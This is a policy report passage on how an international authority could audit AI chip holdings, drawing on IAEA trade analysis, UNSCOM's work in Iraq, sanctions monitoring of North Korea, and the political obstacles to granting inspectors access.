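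The British and American projects were also secret, but people inside them or with access to their papers gave information to the Soviet Union. John Cairncross almost certainly passed on the British report of 1941, and the physicist Klaus Fuchs later supplied a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. The information went to a rival state's intelligence service, which had no obligation to share it. An audit authority might therefore depend on governments to pass on what their sources told them.

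An auditor would also have to decide whether to believe the tips it received. Lavrentiy Beria, the head of the Soviet secret police, suspected that the British report was a trap, and Moscow did not act on it at first. An auditor could test a tip about a hidden data centre by asking chip sellers and the electricity company what they had supplied to the address, and customs services what had been shipped there.

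## What have arms inspectors achieved with trade records?

For about twenty years, nuclear inspectors have compared what states tell them with records of what those states buy and sell. They began after Libya revealed a secret weapons programme that the IAEA had failed to recognise. Libya had built the programme largely from imported parts.

### Libya and the Khan network

Libya admitted to its nuclear weapons programme in December 2003. Its main supplier was a network run by A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani engineer who sold designs and parts for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2008) reports that Libya received 20 assembled centrifuges and parts for another 200 in 1997, and later ordered 10,000 of a more advanced model. Large quantities of parts for these began to arrive in December 2002. The network used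 firms in 13 countries, including Malaysia, Switzerland and Turkey, so each government's export files could show only part of the order.

Before 2003, the IAEA had "weak indications" from Libya but did not know whether they mattered. Tarvainen recalls this in *Unfair Trade* (2009), which he wrote while he headed the agency's trade analysis unit.

Trade records were more useful after Libya confessed, because inspectors could check its account against payment and shipping documents, interviews and samples. Libya first said that it had turned to Khan's network in 1995. After members of the network told the IAEA otherwise, Libya supplied a new timeline in which contact began about a decade earlier, according to the Arms Control Association's *Libya Adds New Pieces to Its Nuclear History*.

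The IAEA graded its confidence in Libya's statements. It called a statement "consistent" if it matched everything the inspectors had found, and "not inconsistent" if there was too little evidence to confirm it but nothing credible against it. It graded Libya's account of the large centrifuge order "consistent" and the account of the programme as a whole "not inconsistent". An AI audit authority could usefully copy this distinction, since a company with no records and a company with good ones may both show no sign of cheating.

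### What the IAEA receives

The trade analysis unit opened in November 2004. Its most detailed information comes from the Additional Protocol, which a state can add to its basic agreement with the IAEA. Under the basic agreement, called a comprehensive safeguards agreement, a state declares its nuclear material and lets inspectors check it. The Additional Protocol gives inspectors access to more places and requires the state to report on equipment as well as material.

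| Source | What the IAEA learns | Must the state provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| Declaration of manufacturing | Who makes sensitive equipment, such as centrifuge parts | Yes, under the Additional Protocol |
| Declaration of exports | Item, quantity, date, intended place of use | Yes, under the Additional Protocol |
| Confirmation of imports | Whether the buyer's country agrees with the seller's | Only if the IAEA asks |
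| Enquiries and refused exports | Who tried to buy something and failed | No |
| Public trade databases, such as UN Comtrade | Trade between countries, by HS code | No |

States report exports quarterly, within 60 days of the end of each quarter. The IAEA may therefore not learn about a shipment until five months after it left.

The voluntary reports cover suspicious orders that suppliers turned down, which customs has no record of because nothing crossed a border. The IAEA began asking governments and companies for these reports in 2006, and had approached about 20 states by the end of 2007. It did so because, as Tarvainen explains, a secret programme has to buy some of its equipment on the open market, and its enquiries leave traces even when they fail.

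Governments have been reluctant to tell inspectors about refused exports routinely. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, made up of exporting countries, told its members about refusals so that a buyer couldn't just try the next country, but in 2009 it did not regularly tell the IAEA. An IAEA proposal that all member states share such information voluntarily had already failed to win agreement in committee. An AI agreement could require chip sellers to report refused orders from the start. The buyers behind the failed $170 million order described earlier tried a second time, and another seller might have been less careful.

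### Looking for questions to ask

Mead, in *A day in the life of an IAEA nuclear trade analyst*, follows Malin Ardhammar, who does this work. Ardhammar collects a state's declarations, trade statistics, company websites and the IAEA's own files on technical aid to the country. She then checks whether they agree on four things:

- the type and quantity of goods
- the dates and places of the transactions
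- the names and addresses of suppliers and recipients
- the activities and facilities that the state has described

Suppose published statistics show that Country A exported reactor parts to Country B, which has declared no reactor. Country B may have a secret reactor, or a clerk may have typed the wrong code. Ardhammar says the goal is to "identify important outliers so that we can ask the necessary questions". The IAEA can then write to the state and, where their agreement allows, send inspectors.

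When a customs code covers several kinds of goods, price can help an analyst tell them apart. *Understanding nuclear trade*, by Versino, Cojazzi and Contini, gives the example of pressure transducers, which measure gas pressure in enrichment plants. Customs services classify them with ordinary pressure gauges, but controlled transducers cost about $1,000. The analysts therefore picked out monthly exports with an average price between $800 and $1,200.

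Filtering by average price works best for small quantities. If a month's trade consists of ten controlled transducers at $1,000 each, the average price reveals them, but adding 990 ordinary gauges at $50 each lowers the average to $59.50 and the filter misses them. Records of individual shipments would avoid this problem if the exporter declared the true price.

Few customs codes are specific enough for nuclear work. Versino, Heine and colleagues (2023), in *Nuclear Trade Atlas 2016–2020*, ranked them with a simple formula:

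**P(nuclear use | code) = P(nuclear use | controlled item) × P(controlled item | code)**

The first factor is the chance that a controlled item is for nuclear use, and the second is the share of trade under a code that consists of that item. Experts roughly estimated both, and only 17 commodities ranked high enough to include. Uranium ore and reactor parts received the highest rating. Even machinery for separating isotopes received only a middle rating, and nickel powder received a low one.

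The IAEA's analysts produced about 90 trade reports in 2017, according to *Responding to verification challenges caused by increasing nuclear-related trade* (Baute and Ardhammar, 2018). That number doesn't measure how successful the reports were. The agency promises confidentiality to the states and companies that help it, and very few discoveries of undeclared nuclear activity through trade analysis are public.

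### What the IAEA can conclude about a state

The IAEA uses trade analysis in its yearly judgement on each state. For states with both agreements, it may reach the "broader conclusion" that all nuclear material in the country remained in peaceful use. It can do so only if it has found no sign of diversion and no worrying indication of undeclared activity.

At the end of 2024, 137 states had both agreements in force, and the IAEA drew the broader conclusion for 75 of them. For 2025 it again drew the conclusion for 75 states and was still evaluating another 63, according to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026). The IAEA could vouch for the absence of undeclared material in only 54% of the states that had accepted its strongest standard rules.

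The total number of states with an Additional Protocol is slightly higher, because a few have one without a comprehensive agreement. The IAEA's *Strengthening the Effectiveness and Improving the Efficiency of Agency Safeguards* (2025) counted 144 in June 2025. Guinea and Somalia joined in 2026, bringing the total to at least 146.

For other states, the IAEA can draw conclusions only about the material they have declared. The IAEA (2019) concluded that Syria's declared material had remained in peaceful use in 2018. In the same report, it repeated that a building destroyed at Dair Alzour had very likely been a reactor that Syria should have declared. Both could be true because the first conclusion did not cover anything hidden. An AI authority that certified only declared clusters could likewise report no problems in a country with a secret one.

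A state can also lose the broader conclusion without doing anything wrong. The IAEA drew it for Ukraine for 2018, but the war has kept inspectors from checking some of the country's declared material, and the agency could not draw it for 2025.

### Iraq's missing growth medium

The best-documented success with trade records came from UNSCOM, the commission that the UN Security Council created after the 1991 Gulf War to disarm Iraq. Iraq denied that it had ever had an offensive biological weapons programme.

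In autumn 1994, UNSCOM inspectors tried to account for the growth medium (food for bacteria) that Iraq had imported. According to a history kept by the Federation of American Scientists, this review strengthened suspicions about a factory called Al Hakam. That December, the inspectors asked several governments for records of sales to Iraq. The news agency JTA, citing intelligence experts, reports that Israel supplied documents on 10 tons of growth medium.

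Inspectors in Iraq accounted for bacterial growth medium much as an auditor would account for chips. The Trench's *Biological weapon monitoring in Iraq* reports that they found 22 tonnes unused at several sites and that another 20 tonnes were missing. Iraq said its hospitals had used the missing medium to diagnose patients. The inspectors rejected this explanation because both the type and the amount were wrong for Iraqi hospitals. *Iraq's Biological Weapons Program* reports that Iraq's supporting paperwork was forged.

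In April 1995, the inspectors told the Security Council there was a high risk that Iraq had used some of its purchases to make biological weapons, because Iraq had failed to show a legitimate use for the purchases (United Nations, 1995). Iraq admitted to an offensive biological weapons programme that July.

UNSCOM had several advantages. It could estimate how much growth medium hospitals needed, and the sellers were abroad, so Iraq could not alter their records. Its inspectors were already in the country and could count what was left. Iraq also had a reason to answer inspectors' questions because it wanted trade sanctions to end. An AI auditor could similarly compare a company's chip purchases with its floor space and power supply, but would often lack the other advantages.

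The same method also left gaps that inspectors could not explain. Iraq had imported chemicals for making VX, a nerve agent, and the amount UNSCOM could not account for was enough to make at least 200 tons of it. Iraq said it had thrown one of the chemicals away and bombing had destroyed the other. Inspectors found traces of both at the places Iraq named, but could not tell how much had been there. In 1999, they were still waiting for several governments to answer questions about Iraq's purchases (United Nations, 1999).

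After the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American-led search teams found no stockpiles of chemical or biological weapons. One gap in Iraq's accounts had led inspectors to a real weapons programme, but others had persisted for years with no hidden arsenal behind them. Likewise, if an auditor found 20,000 chips missing, the gap could point to a hidden project but would not prove that one existed.

### A search through millions of shipments

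The IAEA started from what a state had declared. *Signals in the Noise* (Arterburn, Dumbacher and Stoutland, 2021) describes a two-year project that instead tested whether analysts could find suspicious companies from public trade records alone. C4ADS and the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological risks, ran the project using records of individual shipments. C4ADS held more than 800 million of these records from ten providers.

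Screening by customs code did little to find new suspects, because the codes were too broad. The analysts had more success by following business relationships, a method C4ADS had used on Pakistan:

1. They listed 55 Pakistani entities that the American or Japanese government had linked to the country's nuclear programme.
2. They identified the foreign companies that had supplied them.
3. They looked for other Pakistani companies that bought from the same suppliers.

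The search covered 36,000 shipments and produced 3,080 new "entities of concern". During the research, the United States added to its trade blacklist at least six that C4ADS had rated as particularly risky. Six is about 0.2% of the list, so the list was far too long to treat every entry as a discovery, and the analysts had to rank the entries before investigating any.

The pilot also tried two kinds of machine learning. One program recognised known companies despite misspelled names by also checking their addresses, goods and trading partners. It doubled the number of shipments the analysts could link to known suspects, adding 12,000. It flagged 46 shipments in one batch of 6,179 new ones. Analysts reviewed the 46 in about an hour and found two false alarms. The program was poor at finding companies that nobody had suspected.

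The other program, an autoencoder, was meant to find new ones. An autoencoder learns to compress each record and then rebuild it. The engineers trained it on trade records that excluded companies with reported links to weapons programmes, so it became good at rebuilding records of ordinary shipments. When it rebuilt a record badly, the shipment was unusual, and an analyst checked it.

From 4.3 million records, the autoencoder produced 50 leads, and the United States blacklisted at least four of the companies during the project. One lead was a company about 30 minutes from an enrichment site. It had imported lathes, valves and heat exchangers but had no visible business online or in company registers. The older method had missed this company because it had no recorded trade with known suspects.

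Four out of 50 is a respectable result for a search of this size, but a blacklisting shows only that American officials shared the suspicion. Nobody knows how many secret buyers the records contained, so the result doesn't give a detection rate. Arterburn and colleagues had not yet tested how well the search would work against buyers who changed their behaviour to avoid detection.

The supplier method would need changing for AI chips. A foreign workshop that sells specialised parts to a Pakistani weapons laboratory may have few other customers in Pakistan, so those customers are worth investigating. Almost every AI company buys Nvidia chips, so having Nvidia as a supplier in common with a known smuggler is no reason for suspicion. Sharing a small reseller, freight agent or warehouse would be a much stronger reason. An auditor would therefore need records of the last few sales before delivery,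 which are the hardest records to get.

### Ships bound for North Korea

The UN Panel of Experts on North Korea made the fullest use of shipping records. The Security Council created the small panel in 2009 to report on violations of its sanctions. The panel had no power to search ships. It compared the position signals that ships broadcast with satellite pictures, cargo papers and ownership records, many of them supplied by governments.

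This could expose elaborate deception. In its March 2019 report, the panel described a tanker called the *Yuk Tung*, which took part in an illegal transfer of oil at sea while broadcasting the identity of another ship, the *Maika*, which was off West Africa at the time. The panel could match the names, owners and movements of such ships over several years, which a single customs service could not have done.

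Cargo papers were much less reliable. In August 2016, Egypt stopped a ship called the *Jie Shun* and found about 30,000 rocket-propelled grenades under a load of iron ore. The papers described them as parts for an underwater pump. The panel could trace the voyage and the companies involved only after someone had opened the crates.

Vessel tracking would help less with AI chips than with oil. A tanker has to deliver its oil somewhere, and a satellite can photograph two ships side by side during a transfer. A thousand H100s in eight-chip servers weigh about 16 tonnes, less than a fifth of what a large cargo aircraft can carry. Flight data would show where the aircraft went, but not what it carried.

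The panel's end also shows that a country with a veto can shut down inspectors who are investigating it. Russia vetoed the panel's renewal in March 2024, after the panel had begun looking into reports that Russia was receiving North Korean weapons. The mandate expired at the end of April. That October, eleven countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, set up the Multilateral Sanctions Monitoring Team to continue the work. It publishes reports, but it has no UN mandate, and neither Russia nor China belongs to it.

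In a similar dispute in September 2026, Britain criticised Russia and China for vetoing the mandate of a UN panel of experts on Iran, according to a statement listed by Newsroom America. An AI audit authority would be safer with a permanent mandate, like the IAEA's, than with one that a member under investigation could refuse to renew.

### How AI chips differ from nuclear goods

| | Nuclear goods | AI chips |
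|---|---|---|
| Lawful buyers | Few for whole centrifuges, many for their parts | Many companies, universities and governments |
| Traces at a site | Uranium particles that can remain after a clean-up | Heat and power use, but only while the chips run |
| Makers | Many workshops can make centrifuge parts | Fewer than 20 factories when Scher and Thiergart counted |
| How inspectors count | Uranium by weight, equipment by item | One by one, with serial numbers |
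| Time from delivery to violation | Usually years | Possibly days |

The formula from the *Nuclear Trade Atlas* shows why the number of lawful buyers matters. Suppose a new customs code contained only AI servers, so that an auditor did not have to separate them from ordinary computers. If one AI server in a thousand went to a covert project, the chance that any given shipment was for one would still be only 0.1%. By contrast, a whole centrifuge sent to a country with no declared enrichment would be alarming by itself. A nuclear analyst mostly has to work out what an item is for, whereas an AI auditor would usually know that and would have to work out whether the buyer was honest.

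Physical traces have helped nuclear inspectors when the paperwork was poor. In Libya, inspectors found particles of enriched uranium on centrifuge equipment and could ask where the equipment had been before. Removing a server leaves no comparable trace. Once the chips are gone, an inspector might find strong cooling and thick cables, but these would suit many kinds of computer.

Chips are easier to count than nuclear material. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1% could miscount by 80 kilograms, and the IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for one bomb. Counting chips involves no such measurement error, and a chip's serial number lets an inspector recognise it in another building or country. Smugglers can fake serial numbers, as they allegedly did in the Super Micro case, but an auditor could record the true ones at the few factories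 that make the chips. Khan's network had no such bottleneck, because its middlemen could spread the work over ordinary engineering firms.

The IAEA's workload gives some idea of the staff and equipment an AI authority would need. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, maintained nearly 1,400 cameras and checked more than 24,000 seals, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). With 3,000 visits, inspectors could go to each of the roughly 500 data centres above 10 megawatts six times a year. They could not seal every server, because the world's 20 million leading AI chips would fill about 2.5 million eight-chip machines, about a hundred times the number of seals the IAEA checked, so they would have to seal whole rooms or rely on samples.

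The greatest difference between nuclear programmes and AI training may be speed. The IAEA counts anything up to two years as "near term" when it estimates how long a state would need to make material for a bomb. Libya had centrifuges in 1997 but, by its own account, still had not enriched any uranium in 2003. A report that arrived five months after a shipment could have been early enough to stop the programme. Banned AI training could take only days, so quarterly export reports would be far too slow. The advance notice of chip transfers that Scher and colleagues propose would work better, because the auditor could ask about the buyer while the seller still had the servers.

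## Why would states refuse access, and what could answer them?

An audit authority would need governments' permission to read sales ledgers, get advance notice of chip transfers or visit data centres. The American and Chinese governments, whose consent matters most, have said very little about inspection.

### What Washington and Beijing said in 2026

On 19 November, President Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen that the United States opposed "any form of robust regulation or anything to control and stifle SI", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). SI, short for superintelligence, is his administration's name for AI. *Trump, Çin'deki APEC Zirvesi'nde yapay zekaya yönelik "küreselci düzenlemeye" karşı çıktı* (2026), from the Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı, has "globalist" in place of "robust". The wording matters because a president who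 dislikes global rules would probably object to an international auditor, whereas one who dislikes strict rules might still want someone to count China's chips.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had sounded more cooperative nine days earlier. He said he expected the planned dialogue with China to include sharing methods for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

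Xi Jinping told Trump in Shenzhen that the two countries should coordinate against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, according to the official Chinese account relayed by Xiong in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). In September, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson called for the UN to be the main channel for governing AI (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026). In August, another asked all parties to respect every country's "digital sovereignty" (Xinhua, *China opposes camp-based confrontation on AI*, 2026), a term that usually means a state's control over the data and networks on its territory.

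China's position is more open to an international body, but digital sovereignty would also give it a reason to keep its records within the country. Neither government has announced anything that would let the other inspect its chips or read its trade records.

### Inspection needs consent

Under international law, a treaty binds only the states that join it, and members owe inspectors only the access they agreed to give. An audit authority would therefore have no right to the files of a country outside the agreement, however suspicious its imports looked.

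Foreign sellers would still have records of such a country's purchases. If the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and the main transit countries joined an agreement, their records could account for most of the chips sold to that country, but not for where the chips went after they arrived.

States that join may also change their minds. North Korea had a safeguards agreement with the IAEA when inspectors found signs in 1992 that it had made more plutonium than it declared. In February 1993, the agency asked for special inspections, which go beyond routine visits, at two suspected nuclear waste sites. North Korea refused, saying that these were military sites with nothing nuclear in them, and announced in March that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In June, a day before the withdrawal would have taken effect, North Korea suspended it but still did not allow the special inspections.

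The request was still useful. Other governments could infer from North Korea's refusal that something was probably wrong, and the IAEA's board reported the country to the Security Council within three weeks of the withdrawal announcement. An AI agreement could also penalize refusal by requiring sellers to stop deliveries until inspectors got in. Nvidia did something similar when it put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list for refusing a check. Stopping deliveries would put pressure on a state that needed more imports, but not on one that had stockpiled chips or could make its own.

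The notice a state must give before leaving an agreement would matter too. The Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months, and in that time a thousand H100s could complete seven training runs of the size that the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban. If an AI agreement had the same notice period, inspectors would need to keep their access throughout it.

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention consent in advance to challenge inspections. Any member may demand an inspection of any site in another member's territory at short notice, and the accused state has no right to refuse. The convention's executive council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote. No member has demanded a challenge inspection since the convention took effect in 1997. A government that did so would have to accuse another in public, might have to reveal how it got its information, and would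 look foolish if inspectors found nothing. It might also face a demand in return.

An audit authority could avoid much of this by choosing sites itself. If it chose some at random, a visit would not imply an accusation, and it could add a suspected site to the list without saying which one it suspected. States would have to accept that inspectors would often visit without any particular reason.

### Military secrets

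A full register of AI chips would be valuable to an enemy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026), an article in the military affairs magazine *War on the Rocks*, lists what a foreign monitor might learn while checking a cluster: how fast the state can mobilise computing power, where its bottlenecks are, and which sites do national security work. If the register included addresses, an enemy could also use it as a list of targets.

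Iran has made a similar argument. In June 2025, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites that IAEA inspectors had visited for years. In July, a new Iranian law suspended cooperation with the agency until the country's sites and scientists were safe. Iran had already restricted access in February 2021, when it stopped applying the Additional Protocol. A government deciding whether to register its data centres could reasonably see the bombing as a warning that inspection offers no protection from attack. The bombing doesn't show that the inspectors' data helped anyone target the sites, because foreign governments had known for years where the main ones were.

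Hiding a large data centre's address achieves little, since Epoch AI already puts many of them on a public map. Nuclear rivals have also accepted more sensitive disclosures. Wasil and colleagues point to New START, a treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear weapons and allowed 18 inspections a year. Inspectors could count the warheads on a deployed missile. But the arrangement proved fragile. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023.

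Managed access can limit what inspectors see once they are at a site. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspected state may propose removing sensitive papers, covering equipment and logging off computers. It may also propose that inspectors enter only a set number of buildings, which they choose at random, and that chemical tests show only whether banned or controlled substances are present.

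A visit to a data centre could follow the same pattern:

1. The operator covers project names and switches off screens that show current work.
2. The inspectors choose 60 servers at random from the declared list.
3. Staff open each server, and the inspectors compare its serial numbers with the register.
4. Staff disconnect the server from the network and run a short test to show that its chips work.
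5. The inspectors leave with the test results and any serial numbers that did not match.

A site that runs classified work would be a harder case. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret purposes, and that a treaty might have to cover even those uses. They call the conflict between transparency and security the central political challenge for some of the agreements they study. Managed access can hide what the chips are doing but not how many there are, because the inspectors came to count them. If the number is a military secret, the state must reveal it, keep the site outside the agreement or refuse to sign.

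### Customers and prices

Companies have their own reasons to object. A sales ledger shows who buys from whom, how much, and at what discount. A chip designer that knew a rival's prices could undercut them, and a cloud company that knew when another's servers would arrive could time its own launch accordingly. Even if an auditor promised to keep the data secret, a single leak could do irreversible damage.

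In July 2001, after more than six years of negotiations, the United States rejected a draft protocol that would have added declarations and visits to the Biological Weapons Convention. Its delegate argued that the protocol would do little to verify compliance and would put national security and confidential business information at risk. The convention still has no standing inspection system. Daley adds that disputes over biodefence and export controls contributed to the failure, and that the technology made political agreement harder. A tank for growing microbes may produce beer, vaccines or a weapon, and the building that houses it may contain many unrelated commercial secrets.

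The inside of an AI data centre can be just as ambiguous, but a chip sale is simpler. The auditor needs to know which model of chip was sold, how many, and where they went, and needs the price mainly to check whether the goods were described truthfully. An office in each member's government, called a national authority, could collect the full records and forward only what the auditor needs. The Chemical Weapons Convention already requires each member to set up such an office, which typically gathers declarations from companies and sends them to the convention's inspectors.

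| Record | National authority sees | Auditor sees for every sale | Auditor sees in a spot check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model and quantity | Everything | Everything | Everything |
| Buyer | Name and owner | A code number | Name and owner |
| Serial numbers | Everything | Encrypted numbers | Everything |
| Price | Exact price | Whether it fits the description | Exact price, if disputed |

The spot checks are essential because a national authority could protect a covert project by changing the records before forwarding them. The auditor would choose a few sales at random and ask to see the original invoices, preferably from the seller and the buyer separately. Companies would have to reveal confidential details of only those sales.

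Code numbers would also hide the links between one buyer's subsidiaries in different countries, unless the national authorities agreed on a single code for the ultimate owner. They could do that only where they knew who the owner was.

### Matching lists without reading them

The encrypted serial numbers in the table would let the auditor compare an exporter's list with an importer's without reading either. Scrambling each number with a public formula would not protect it, because serial numbers follow patterns, so anyone could scramble every possible number and look for matches. A method called private set intersection adds secret keys:

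1. Each country turns every serial number on its list into a large number, *h*, with the same public formula.
2. The exporter raises each *h* to a secret power, *a*, and the importer raises each of its own to a different secret power, *b*. Both keep only the remainder after dividing by a very large prime number, which makes it impractical to work backwards.
3. They swap lists, and each raises the other's numbers to its own secret power.
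4. The auditor compares the results. A chip on both lists has the same final code, because **(hᵃ)ᵇ = (hᵇ)ᵃ**.

Suppose the exporter lists 10,000 chips and the importer lists 9,600 of them, so the auditor learns that 400 are missing. If the importer shuffles the exporter's list before returning it, nobody learns which 400 they are. If the list stays in order, the exporter can look up the missing chips and ask their buyer about them. The two countries could agree to shuffle the lists routinely and repeat the comparison in order whenever more than, say, 100 chips were missing.

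This protects honest companies well, but it checks only whether statements match. An importer that had moved 400 chips to a secret site could still list them at a declared one, and all 10,000 would match. Inspectors would have to visit the declared site to discover that the 400 were missing.

The comparison also has to run on a computer that both sides trust. Harack and colleagues propose a data centre that rival states verify together and could use to run calculations on confidential data. Their proposal is for checking AI work, but the same data centre could match trade records, which would be a much smaller job.

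### Laws that keep trade data confidential

Even a willing company may not be free to answer an auditor. In the United States, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal employees to disclose confidential business information unless the law authorises it. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 keeps licence applications from the public unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing them is in the national interest. The census statutes protect export filings similarly.

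Article 12 of the European Union's Union Customs Code binds customs authorities to professional secrecy, but lets them share confidential information with the authorities of other countries for customs cooperation under an international agreement. An audit authority would be an international organisation, not another country's customs service, so the EU might have to amend the article or pass a separate law.

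China's rules are the strictest for companies. Article 36 of its Data Security Law, in force since September 2021, forbids organisations and individuals in China to give data stored there to foreign judicial or law enforcement bodies without official approval. A company that breaks this rule can be fined up to five million yuan (about $700,000) if the consequences are serious. An audit authority might not count as a judicial or law enforcement body, but few companies would risk a fine by relying on that.

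These laws mostly stop officials and companies from disclosing data on their own initiative, but governments can still agree to share it. The American statutes have exceptions for disclosures that the law authorises or the national interest requires, the European code provides for international agreements, and under Article 36, Chinese authorities should handle foreign requests according to the treaties China has joined. If companies reported to their own national authority, as they already do for customs, they would not have to send data to a foreign body.

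National laws can also reduce the access that a treaty grants. The American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, although the convention gives no such right. The law also requires a warrant if the owner of a private site does not consent. A warrant protects the owner's rights and need not block the inspection, but waiting for a judge could take longer than a banned training run. An AI agreement could list acceptable reasons for delay and limit any delay to a set number of hours. It couldn't stop a legislature from adding exceptions later, so the auditor would have to treat each new exception as a gap in its coverage.

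### Rules written by the states with the factories

Most countries have no advanced chip factory and would have little say in an agreement that the United States and China drafted. Yet they would be easier to audit than those two, because every chip they owned would appear in a foreign seller's records, whereas a country with factories could understate its own production. A large power could therefore hide thousands of servers under an agreement that required a university in a small country to register three.

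The Non-Proliferation Treaty has treated its members unequally since 1970. Members without nuclear weapons accept inspections of all their nuclear material, while the five recognised nuclear powers choose which of their civilian sites to open to inspectors. Most countries joined anyway, partly because the treaty offered them help with peaceful nuclear technology and committed the nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Many of them complain that the nuclear powers have not kept that commitment.

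An AI agreement could be fairer from the start if it divided inspections among chip owners in proportion to their computing power. If inspectors made 3,000 visits a year, about as many as the IAEA, Google would get about 750, because it has a quarter of the world's computing power. All Chinese companies together, with just over 5%, would get about 150, and most small countries would get none in a typical year. The auditor would still have to reserve some visits for places that had declared very few chips, because a proportional split would send inspectors mainly to the companies that had declared the most.

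Reciprocal auditing would help persuade large powers to grant access. Chinese inspectors could join visits to American sites, and American inspectors could join visits to Chinese sites, under the same rules and in equal numbers. Each side would then know that any demand for more access would also apply to its own data centres. The country with more chips and better technology would still have more to lose from each visit.

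Countries with few chips would need a different incentive, most obviously access to computing power. Giving them chips would create more hardware for the auditor to watch, and Harack and colleagues warn that sharing resources requires the giver to tolerate some risk of misuse. Time on a monitored cloud service would carry less risk, because the hardware would stay where inspectors could count it. Harack and colleagues also judge that states could verify a shared international AI project today, since its members can see how it uses their contributions.

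Some governments already have competing offers. Asia Times (2026) reports that China announced AI partnerships with 28 countries in July, mainly in the Global South. In August, Xinhua reported on an American plan to tell members of a US-led AI partnership that they could not also belong to duplicate initiatives. A country that depends on one side for chips might fear losing that supply if it joined the wrong inspection system. Guaranteeing supply to every member that passes its audits would address this fear, but the chip-making countries would have to give up some of their leverage over buyers.

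### Who else would use the data

An audited state also has to trust that its records will be used only for the audit, and China has particular reason to doubt this. Days before the November summit, the United States moved to restrict several countries from giving Chinese companies remote access to advanced chips, according to Business Standard's *Trump warns against robust regulations that would 'stifle' AI industry* (2026). If China then gave an audit authority a list of where its companies rented computing abroad, and Washington obtained it, American officials could use the list to decide which providers to restrict next.

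International inspection teams have included spies before. In 1999, American officials acknowledged that intelligence agents had worked under cover on UNSCOM's teams in Iraq. Iraq had long accused the inspectors of spying, and the disclosure helped discredit them. UNSCOM had borrowed staff from governments that continued to pay their salaries, but the body that replaced it employed its staff directly.

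An AI authority could do the same from its first day. It could also delete sales data after a fixed period, record every search its employees made, and let the audited state examine those records. States could agree to bar declarations as evidence in export control cases. These rules would make misuse easier to detect and punish, but a government would still know whatever it had learned.

If China honestly registered its smuggled chips, their serial numbers would lead American investigators to the original buyers, and perhaps to resellers and transport companies that are still operating. Leaving the chips out would protect those businesses, but the auditor could not tell whether chips were missing for that reason or because they were being used in a covert project.

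An amnesty would give China a reason to declare smuggled chips. For example, the United States could promise not to prosecute anyone over chips that appeared in the register within its first 120 days, the deadline in the draft by Scher and colleagues. American prosecutors would have to give up cases, and members of Congress would probably object to rewarding smugglers. The auditor would get a much more accurate count of China's opening stock, which it could hardly get any other way. China might still worry that the United States would use the information to close the smuggling routes.

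### Does better monitoring make agreement harder?

Daley argues that objections like these reinforce one another. A government that fears spying restricts what monitors can see, which leaves more doubt about whether it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in other countries use that doubt to demand stricter checks, which would reveal more and so increase the fear of spying. Better analysis software may make this worse, because it can find both more violations and more secrets in the same data. Daley concludes that a technically stronger monitor can make an agreement less likely.

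The main historical example is the negotiation over a nuclear test ban in early 1963. Instruments could not always distinguish an underground explosion from an earthquake, so both sides discussed inspections. The Soviet Union offered three a year and the United States asked for seven. Daley points out that both numbers were political judgements about how much doubt was acceptable, not the results of a technical calculation. The talks failed to produce a complete ban.

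Better monitoring has also helped make agreements possible. According to Harack and colleagues, new ways of verifying missiles widened the options for arms control late in the Cold War and eventually enabled the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987. The political climate had also improved by then, so technology may deserve only part of the credit, but more intrusive checks did not prevent the agreement.

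Daley's argument depends on disclosure growing about as fast as detection. That is plausible for instruments that monitor a training run, because the signals that reveal a forbidden run may also reveal how a laboratory works. With trade records, spot checks can increase detection faster than disclosure. Suppose each record covers one eight-chip server, and opening a false record always reveals that it is false.

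| Share of records opened | Chance of finding at least one of 3 false records (24 chips) | Chance of finding at least one of 125 false records (1,000 chips) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3% | 72% |
| 5% | 14% | 99.8% |
| 20% | 49% | Nearly 100% |

An auditor who opened 5% of the records would almost certainly catch someone who lied about a thousand chips, and companies could keep the other 95% private. The auditor would have to open 20% of the records to have an even chance of detecting a hidden cluster just above the draft treaty's registration threshold, and far more to be confident of detecting it. Daley's warning therefore applies much more strongly to agreements with low thresholds. The table's odds for the thousand chips are optimistic, because a cheat could put them all on one invoice, which the auditor would have only a 5% chance of opening.

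Daley warns that even a narrow report can become revealing when someone compares it with power use, satellite images, hiring, publications and supply chains, the same sources an auditor would use to find a covert project. Suppose the authority publishes only the number of chips in each country, and one country's total rises from 40,000 to 52,000 in a month when a single data centre opens. Anyone who reads the local news can work out that the new site has about 12,000 chips. Publishing totals once a year, rounded to the nearest 10,000, would hide this better, but it would also give other members less information.

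National intelligence agencies already make such comparisons without a treaty, so the harm should be measured by how much the authority's data would add to what they know. The data might add almost nothing about a giant site with published plans, but it could expose a small military cluster that no satellite has noticed. Daley proposes that states test this before they negotiate, by letting experts try to extract secrets from sample reports and measuring how much they learn. An audited state should also be able to check what the monitors collected and kept. Daley calls this requirement "filterability", and concedes that nobody knows whether monitoring of frontier AI can meet it against a hostile government.

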